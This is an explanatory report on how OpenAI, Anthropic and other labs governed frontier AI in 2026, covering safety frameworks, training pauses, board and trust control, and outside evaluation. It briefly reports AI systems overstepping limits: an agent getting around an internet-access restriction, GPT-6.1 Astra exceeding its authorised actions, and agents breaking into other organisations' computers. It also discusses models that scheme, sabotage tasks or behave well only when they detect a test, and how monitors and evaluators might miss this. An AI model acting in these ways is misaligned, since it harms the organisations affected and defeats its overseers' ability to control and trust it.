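OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes several further restrictions. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which software scores a model's attempts at tasks and adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs, and restarted it on 28 August.

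OpenAI set stricter rules for Astra than for somewhat weaker models. From 7 August, it monitored every use of Astra with tools, whereas it required this for the weaker models only in training and testing. Work on Astra also had to meet the company's strictest security standard. Some of it did, but a "significant number" of tasks were still on hold on 18 August because OpenAI had not yet moved them to more secure systems.

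OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If the monitoring software finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff, who are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

It is hard to say how much of this the framework caused. OpenAI would probably have tightened security after the Hugging Face attack even without it, since another attack could have brought lawsuits and more attention from Congress. The company gave both events as reasons for slowing down. The clearest sign of the framework's influence is that OpenAI added rules specifically for Astra on the day it decided the model might be Critical.

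The framework also required OpenAI to stop developing a Critical model until it had worked out what safeguards that level needed. OpenAI wrote many of its new security requirements that summer while some work on Astra continued. OpenAI could fairly argue that the halt did not yet apply, because "cannot rule out" is not the same as a finding that a model is Critical. But a company that expects to reach a threshold has a strong reason to delay the finding until its safeguards are ready, and only OpenAI could decide when the evidence was good enough.

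On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model for cyberattacks, and two days later it began releasing the model. Only a small group of testers got access to Astra's full cybersecurity abilities. The release was consistent with the framework, which allows a company to release even a Critical model if the safeguards reduce the risk enough. OpenAI's leadership had the final say on whether Astra's safeguards did.

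Customers can confirm that the public version refuses certain requests. They have to take OpenAI's word for most of the rest, including what the tests before 7 August found, how much work the company paused and how much the delays cost. OpenAI had reasons to exaggerate both the pause and the danger, because a long pause makes a company look responsible and a model that is too dangerous to sell freely sounds very capable.

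### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Days earlier, OpenAI had said it would pause training, testing and other work involving tools for its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access.

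The framework doesn't seem to have required OpenAI to shelve the model. Its High and Critical levels measure a model's capabilities, but the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra was how it tended to behave. OpenAI had put some related dangers, such as evading safeguards and deliberately underperforming on tests, among its research categories. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* describes these as areas that OpenAI did not yet understand well enough to test properly. If that is right, OpenAI relied largely on its own judgement for its most cautious release decision of the year.

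OpenAI also had a commercial reason to wait. A business that asks an agent to tidy a database does not want it to explore the payroll system, so a model that exceeds its instructions is a worse product. OpenAI's decision is good evidence that it will hold back a model that might embarrass it or harm its customers, but weaker evidence of what it would do with a model that customers loved and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

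OpenAI had already said on 18 August that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as release and to suit future models better. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dated from 2023. OpenAI could use the revision to bind itself more tightly, for example by setting a threshold for models that exceed their authority, or to write a looser rule for the next Astra.

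### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The most important amendment to any of these frameworks is version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. In earlier versions, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with a list of measures Anthropic plans to take by itself and a second list of measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

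Anthropic's reason is that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If Anthropic paused while its competitors carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its ability to study the most advanced models and influence how others build them. The pause could therefore leave the world less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

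The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish risk reports every three to six months and a "roadmap" of safety goals, and to grade its own progress on those goals publicly. One goal was to build a system that found ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, nearly three months early. The roadmap may well produce useful work, but its goals are not hard commitments, and missing one would not stop Anthropic from releasing a model.

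Critics objected mainly that Anthropic had dropped its promise. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, argued that if Anthropic had only ever meant to pause when others did, it could have said so from the start. The old text read like an unconditional promise, and some people presumably supported the company or went to work there because of it. In the autumn, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed the change among reasons to doubt Anthropic's intentions. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied by listing costly things the company had done for safety, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China.

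Amodei's examples are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety. But they don't really answer the objection, because a promise is supposed to tell people what a company will do even when it no longer wants to do it. Researchers at GovAI, an institute that studies AI policy, took a middle position. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that being honest about constraints is better than keeping a commitment on paper and breaking it in practice. But the researchers also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

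On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said on its policy page that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic therefore removed its promise to pause when its thresholds were starting to matter. The timing does not prove that the company changed the policy to avoid a pause, since crossing that threshold would have required it to show how it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models.

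### What happened when Anthropic reached a threshold

Anthropic worries about automated research because AI that speeds up AI research could bring all the other dangers much sooner. Under the current policy, a company crosses the threshold if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI could double the pace of progress.

Anthropic defines a doubling in the pace of progress as making two years' normal progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold improvement overall. Two such years would give an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9), so the developer would have to achieve 81-fold in a single year, not 18-fold, to double its pace.

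Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and again in July. The July version clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI. Anthropic said it wanted to identify the start of runaway self-improvement and had found this hard to define, though a suspicious reader might think it was raising the threshold to avoid crossing it.

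In November, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published the results of an investigation inside Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so progress could have been well below or well above the threshold. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

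Anthropic's August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) adds that, by METR's calculation, the private version of Anthropic's report implied a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not giving its official view, thought Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the time METR reported.

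On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner found the statement in an amendment to the company's prospectus, the document it had to file before selling shares to the public. Anthropic based its finding on what it expected from future models and its overall progress, and said that Mythos 5.2, released the day before, had probably not crossed the threshold by itself. It also admitted that in the past it had noticed accelerations only after they happened. That makes it sensible to act on forecasts, but Anthropic did not publish its forecasts, so outsiders could not check them.

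If the July revision was an attempt to avoid crossing the threshold, it failed within four months. Anthropic deserves some credit for declaring that it had crossed the threshold when the evidence was fairly ambiguous and the timing was commercially bad, nine days before its shares began trading.

However, crossing the threshold did not require a halt. Anthropic can continue training while it does the work the policy requires. It must carry out ambitious security research, log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for problems, and test its models more thoroughly for signs that they might act against people's wishes. It must also get an outside review of a risk report whenever the published version leaves out important information.

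### What the frameworks say about rivals

Anthropic's policy makes three promises that depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic is about to build a model that crosses the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that nobody else will do so soon, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic loses its lead. If all its close competitors can already make strong arguments for the safety of such models, Anthropic must match their safeguards before going ahead. If one competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy cheaply, Anthropic will make a significant effort to copy it, but won't necessarily delay its model to do so.

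None of these covers the situation Anthropic said it was preparing for, in which competitors are close behind and careless. In that case the company is free to pause but has not promised to, and it would have to explain its decision. If it defends a risky model mainly by arguing that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable, its board and the trust that appoints some of the directors must approve the report.

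By contrast, OpenAI's clause lets the company loosen an existing requirement. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed and that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger, and it would announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework likewise said that Google might adopt its own precautions only if others adopted similar ones.

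Each of these clauses is reasonable on its own, but together they reserve the right of several companies to follow a careless competitor, and each company might cite another as its justification. The conditions in OpenAI's clause are meant to prevent this, but OpenAI would decide whether it had met them.

### Whether competition undermines self-restraint

The argument that competition weakens safeguards is that they take money and time, and customers can switch to whichever company has the best model. A company that pauses by itself loses revenue, and perhaps staff who want to work on the most advanced systems, while its competitors train the dangerous model anyway. This gives a profit-seeking company a reason to relax its rules. A public-spirited company has a reason too if it thinks it would handle the technology better than its competitors. All the companies might prefer to slow down together,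 but none wants to go first.

Anthropic's finances suggest that it faces real pressure to release models quickly. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that more than 80% of the company's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Six weeks is nearly a quarter of six months. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures could slow the company's progress compared with less constrained competitors. Legal experts told NPR for *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) that commercial demands may cloud decisions about delaying risky models now that Anthropic is publicly traded.

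Yet companies did slow down in 2026. Besides OpenAI's pauses, there was a delay at Anthropic. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted to protect the weights better and improve alignment, meaning that the model does what people intend. It also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

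Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that, besides delaying the model, the company was moving over 100 employees to safety and security work, on top of dozens it had already moved. It had also built tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable, although safety research is exempt.

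Amodei said that no incident had prompted the November delay, which makes it a better test of the competition argument than OpenAI's August pause. He also said that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of safety than it had at the time, which is close to what the promise it abandoned in February would have required. The public text of the policy probably did not compel Anthropic to wait, so the delay seems to have been voluntary. The policy required a delay if Anthropic had a clear lead, and Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

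Outsiders can't easily check whether the delay happened. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the new training run begin. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before its shares began trading. But the post also notes that the prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in October. A false statement there could expose the company to legal claims, so the delay is probably real, though only Anthropic knows how much it lost by waiting.

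Investors did not obviously punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But a stock index company was adding Anthropic to its indexes that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the delay.

The pauses count against the strongest version of the competition argument, that no company will ever slow down unless its competitors do. They are compatible with a weaker version, that a company will accept a delay if it is short compared with its lead. OpenAI's pause lasted a few weeks. Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June, and Amodei later said that this had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months, which may be about as much as a company will give up. Competitors were also under some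 of the same pressure in the autumn. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI had all supported Amodei's September call to slow down, so Anthropic may have expected to lose less ground than it would have a year earlier.

Whether weeks are enough depends on how hard the safety problems are. If Anthropic mostly needs to move its weights to more secure computers, six weeks might help a great deal. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are not close to knowing how to align an AI far more capable than people. On that view, no company could solve the problem by pausing on its own, since it would fall behind long before it finished. Lifland wants a pause and then an international agreement.

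Amodei thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but he too wants the law to slow it down. He said that Anthropic would extend its delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be more expensive than the original delay, especially if OpenAI or Google had released a better model by then.

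## Who inside the company can refuse

Senior executives decide which models to release at OpenAI and Anthropic. But a board of directors can dismiss the chief executive, so directors who object strongly enough can usually stop a release. Whether they would depends partly on their legal duties and partly on who can replace them.

### Whom directors answer to

In an ordinary American corporation, stockholders elect the directors, who owe their duties to the corporation and its stockholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the board chooses and oversees the chief executive, and the executives hire everyone else. Such a board can still turn down a profitable release. Courts rarely second-guess an informed business decision, and directors could argue that a disaster would ruin the company. That argument would be weaker if people outside the company would suffer most of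 the harm while the company kept the profits.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which gives their directors more discretion. They must balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, defines that benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term good. The law doesn't set how much weight each interest gets. A director complies if she is informed, has no conflict of interest and doesn't decide something that no sensible person would approve. A board could therefore probably either release a risky model or hold it back without breaking the law.

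People harmed because a company neglected its mission cannot sue under this law. Only stockholders can ask a court to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 therefore greatly lowered the stake needed to sue. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, according to Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion*, so a 2% stake was worth about $19 billion. After the listing, $2 million worth was enough, which was about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price of $97.17, reported in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). A stockholder would still have to show that the directors' decision was indefensible, and her complaint might well be that they gave up too much profit for safety.

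### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, which still controls the company. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation kept about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint and remove all the company's directors. The foundation's own directors choose their successors, so investors cannot vote them out.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California had a say in OpenAI's restructuring because they supervise charities, and they allowed it on several conditions. When the company's directors decide a question of safety or security, they may consider only the mission, not stockholders' profits, which is much stricter than the usual duty to balance competing interests. The foundation also keeps a Safety and Security Committee, which can order safeguards or halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.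 The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but may observe its board meetings. OpenAI must also tell Delaware's attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The committee's independence was limited at first. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was not on the company's board, but the other three members were, as were nearly all the foundation's directors. The agreement gave OpenAI a year to ensure that at least two foundation directors, including Kolter, were not on the company's board. In November 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release.

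If the foundation neglects its mission, the attorneys general can take it to court, but other people have a harder time doing so. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its charitable purpose, but a court dismissed his case in 2026 because he filed it too late, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* (2026).

The nonprofit's board already had full legal control in November 2023, when four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered him a job, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him there. Within five days OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. The dispute wasn't about whether to release a particular model, but directors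 who dismissed a chief executive over a release could face the same threat. If employees carried it out, the board would still control the weights but would lose most of the people who knew how to run and improve them.

A stock listing could put more pressure on the foundation. OpenAI filed a draft prospectus confidentially in June 2026, so outsiders cannot yet read what it says about control. The company said some of its plans were probably easier to carry out while it was private, and a listing may come in 2027. A commentator told Fortune (2026) that if OpenAI's structure lowered the price investors would pay, he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. The attorneys general could refuse, but both are elected, so OpenAI could wait and ask their successors.

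### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic gives an outside trust a part in choosing its board. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, describes how a group of experts in AI and ethics would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of the directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. It owns a single special share that pays no dividends.

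Anthropic's trust has no authority over the company's daily management or strategy, according to the prospectus cited in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* (NDTV Profit) reports that the trust can't dismiss Dario Amodei either. To stop a release he supported, the trustees would have to persuade the directors they had chosen or replace them with people who would vote against him.

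The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the trust has four of the seven board seats. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three directors by itself and ordinary stockholders elect three. The trust nominates the seventh director, who fills its fourth seat, but the board's nominating committee must consent to that director's appointment or removal, and the founders will probably control the committee. Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, sits on it. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* explains that Nasdaq normally wants independent directors on such a committee but makes an exception for companies under a controlling holder, here the trust.

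The trust therefore cannot seat four directors of its own choosing without the committee's consent, and it needs four to outvote the others. It had not filled all its seats before the listing, either. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found the seat still vacant on 7 October. This left three directors chosen by the trust and three by stockholders. Under the rules then in force, Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could probably have decided an evenly split vote on a release.

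The listing strengthened the founders. Together they own about 10% of Anthropic, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), but a company they set up now holds one share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general matters, enough to elect the three ordinary directors. The ordinary voting shares carry the other 49.9%, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* calculates. These include the founders' own shares and those sold on the stock exchange. Selling more shares to the public won't reduce the 50.1%.

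Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use this share, so Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of them can control it. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the ordinary voting shares. The founders can't tie if all seven vote yes or no, but if one of them left, the remaining six could split three against three, and the holders of the ordinary shares would decide.

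It has been unclear for years whether stockholders can abolish the trust. Before the listing, AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that stockholders could apparently overrule or modify the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. According to Fortune, a supermajority of investors could end the trust. loops found no such power in the company's charter and concluded that it must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret in early October.

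Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders can now overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees other than the founders get a special class of share that votes only on certain matters. An employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how much of her stock she has pledged to charity. If this reading is right, neither the outside investors nor the founders can remove the trust by themselves. The employees' votes are a real check, but a new engineer who has pledged nothing would have few votes or none.

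Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). The board also has a safety and risk committee, which the White House Accord provides for as well. In October its members were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official. People from other fields may be better at resisting an enthusiastic research team, but they would depend heavily on Anthropic's staff to interpret test results.

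### Google, Meta and SpaceX

Google has no outside trust or foundation. Its parent company, Alphabet, is an ordinary corporation. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold slightly more than half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Google's chief executive can stop a release, Alphabet's board can dismiss him, and Page and Brin can replace the board if they vote together.

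At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and chairman and has about 60% of the shareholder votes. The directors could formally dismiss him, but he could then elect new directors who would reinstate him. A safety team at Meta can block a model only as long as Zuckerberg accepts its decision.

Elon Musk's xAI registered as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 but had given up that status by May 2024, which shows how easily a private company with a dominant owner can drop a stated mission. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, gave Musk shares with extra votes before it listed in June 2026. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts Musk's concentrated power with Anthropic's plan to divide power among seven people.

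| Company | Who can stop a release | Who can remove that person |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The chief executive, the company's board, or the foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The board can dismiss the chief executive; the foundation can replace the board and the committee |
| Anthropic | The chief executive or the board | The board can dismiss the chief executive; the trust and the founders choose the directors |
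| Google | Google's chief executive or Alphabet's board | The board can dismiss the chief executive; Page and Brin can together replace the board |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | In practice, nobody without his consent |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Musk | Probably nobody without his consent |

### What staff can do

An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous usually has no authority to stop it. She can complain to her manager, use an internal reporting channel, resign or speak publicly. Most American employers can dismiss staff without giving a reason, although some state laws protect whistleblowers.

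AI companies also require employees to sign confidentiality agreements. They have good reason to, since an employee who described the security around the weights could help somebody steal them. But the same agreement can discourage her from revealing that a safety test was rushed.

Non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, are harder to defend. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign one and that people who refused could lose shares they had earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, thought he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI then released most former employees from the agreements and said it would not take back anyone's shares. That July, Anthropic acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses and said it would not enforce them against people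 who raised safety concerns.

OpenAI runs a hotline for anonymous reports, and Anthropic's October 2024 safety policy let staff report breaches anonymously to the Responsible Scaling Officer. Because this officer also helps decide on releases, an employee might be reporting a decision to someone who helped make it. Anthropic addressed this by promising a way to take complaints about the officer to a director. Such channels work best when someone has broken a rule, and an employee who thinks the company correctly followed a bad rule may have nothing to report.

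Resigning draws attention to a problem, but employees who leave lose their influence inside the company. Jan Leike co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future AI systems. He left in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", but OpenAI continued to release models.

A large group of employees is harder to ignore. More than 1,100 had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter when it appeared in July 2026, and in September Amodei used nearly the same phrase as the title of his own call to slow down. The letter may have made it easier for him to take that position, though he could have done so anyway. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. In 2023, over 90% of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and they succeeded in bringing Altman back.

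A public listing may make it financially easier for employees to resign. Employees of a private company often can't sell their shares until the company arranges a sale, so they may hesitate to annoy it. Anthropic's employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading, and most will be free to sell the rest within 180 days. But they can now also see from the daily share price how much a delayed model costs them.

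### Whether the structures would hold

The best argument for these arrangements is that an impatient investor can't force a release. Somebody who bought every publicly traded Anthropic share would still lose a vote to the founders and could not choose the trust's directors. The prospectus also warns that the company may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission, at stockholders' expense. When Anthropic delayed its next model eleven days after the listing, stockholders who objected could only complain or sell their shares.

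The delay is decent evidence that the company's structure allows caution. It doesn't show that the structure would make the company cautious if the founders no longer wanted to be, because Amodei announced the delay himself and nobody had to overrule him. The founders have promised to give 80% of their wealth to charity, which weakens their personal motive to hurry, but charities would also receive more if the share price were higher.

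Protecting a company from investors can also protect it from those who want it to be more careful. For years, activist stockholders tried to raise concerns about children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, but the company resisted them, and Zuckerberg's votes insulated him from their pressure. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve those concerns, according to The Straits Times.

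Special shares do not remove the pressure to earn money either. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year at that rate. It had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September and raised another $107 billion by selling shares in November, so it could easily survive a delay of a few months. A pause of several years would be much harder to survive, because it would still owe the money while its older models lost customers.

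Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told reporters that the real test would come when the public benefit became costly. Time may be as big a problem as money. A company can release a model in an afternoon, while trustees who disagree with the directors might need weeks to find replacements and get the founders' committee to approve one. The trustees would also have to learn about the danger early enough to act, and most of what they know comes from the executives they might want to stop.

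## What outsiders can see

Anthropic's trustees can question the company's executives, but customers, journalists and most researchers know only what a developer publishes, what they notice while using its products, and what a few invited evaluators may report. In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. Later accounts of these break-ins give some idea of how much outsiders normally miss.

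### System cards and risk reports

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards. For most closed models, this is the most detailed public evidence available. But the company chooses the tests, runs many of them itself and decides what to publish. If a card doesn't mention a test, a reader can't tell whether nobody ran it or the result was bad.

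A card also describes one model at one moment. The card for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 said that the company's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR, the nonprofit that investigated Anthropic in the autumn, put the factor at 1.9. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Both figures could be right, but someone who read only the card would have missed the effect of the unreleased models.

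Risk reports cover some of the models that a company uses only internally, but the public versions are incomplete. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report, it saw a draft of Anthropic's internal review and five passages that are redacted in the public version. It also got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Readers of the public version have to trust METR that the five passages wouldn't change their understanding of the risks.

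The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, scores companies on how much they disclose. Its December 2025 edition scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company says where it got its training data. The average score was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were especially secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models after release.

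Some of the fall may be due to the method, since the researchers had added new indicators and scored several companies for the first time. The index also measures disclosure, not safety. A company gets the point for publishing a test result even if the result is alarming, and a careful company that publishes little scores poorly.

### How an outside test works

Developers also invite other organisations to test their models. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given evaluators early versions of its models before release. The testers for its o3 model in 2025 included the American and British governments' AI safety institutes and three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said these testers had received both early checkpoints (copies saved during training) and the versions it was considering for launch.

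OpenAI describes such work as open-ended testing, in which the outside team uses its own methods to examine a particular capability. But OpenAI picks the team and has a large say in which capability it examines. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Apollo looked at deception, sabotage and "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues a goal of its own, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. A team hired to test a model's knowledge of viruses would have no particular reason to notice any of these.

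How much an evaluator can learn about a model depends heavily on her access to it. She can use the public version to check whether the model refuses a dangerous request, but she needs a version without safeguards to estimate what a thief could do with the weights. She may also want the reasoning text the model writes before it answers, which companies often summarise or hide from customers. This text might reveal that the model behaved well only because it identified the situation as a possible test. She needs internal records to find out how the model behaves in the company's own work.

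Outside evaluators can also miss rare behavior because their time is limited. Suppose a model sabotages one task in every 1,000. An evaluator with time for 300 tasks has only a 26% chance of seeing sabotage at least once (1 − 0.999^300). With 3,000 tasks, the chance rises to 95%. A developer that gives the model a million tasks a month would expect about 1,000 cases a month, so its logs might contain plenty of evidence of sabotage that a careful outsider never saw.

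Government institutes may be able to use classified knowledge about weapons that private evaluators lack, and they don't depend on developers for income. In the United States, however, they can test a model only if its developer agrees.

Even a long test has limits. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, said it was very difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the situations tested. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said that testing gets less accurate as systems become more complex, and that when several agents work together, "It's a mess." Both spoke to NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

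### Who may publish and who pays

In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's account of the danger from misaligned models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that the reviewers worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check. That is reassuring about this review, but we can infer less from it about the system, because the public might never hear of a review that a company had vetoed.

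A contract can restrict what an evaluator publishes even if it doesn't give the developer a veto. Reuters reported in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* that it had seen a contract barring an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Evaluators often need such information to support their conclusions.

Some evaluators refuse payment to protect their independence. METR took no money from Anthropic for its autumn investigation, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Refusing payment removes one source of pressure, but evaluators still depend on the company for future access.

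METR has been fairly open about this problem. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used models internally. METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, though it stood by its conclusions. One commenter thought a footnote might be the report's most important part. By the commenter's account, METR acknowledged there that any company could have left the process silently, that METR had set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and that it had held back some unflattering claims to preserve its working relationships.

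A buyer choosing between Claude and Gemini would have found those comparisons useful. But METR could hardly have made them without the companies' participation, so it probably had to choose between softening its report and covering fewer than four companies.

### What Anthropic let METR see

METR's autumn investigation went much deeper. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined data on computing power, staffing and unreleased models.

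This kind of access lets an evaluator discard bad evidence as well as find good evidence. In the company's informal Slack polls, some employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because employees had put little effort into their answers and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. An outsider who had seen only a leaked poll might have drawn a much more dramatic conclusion.

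But readers could not check much of METR's reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions matter because the data allow quite different answers. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other reasonable choices of method, and including other developers' models lowered it to 1.4. METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but not what it showed.

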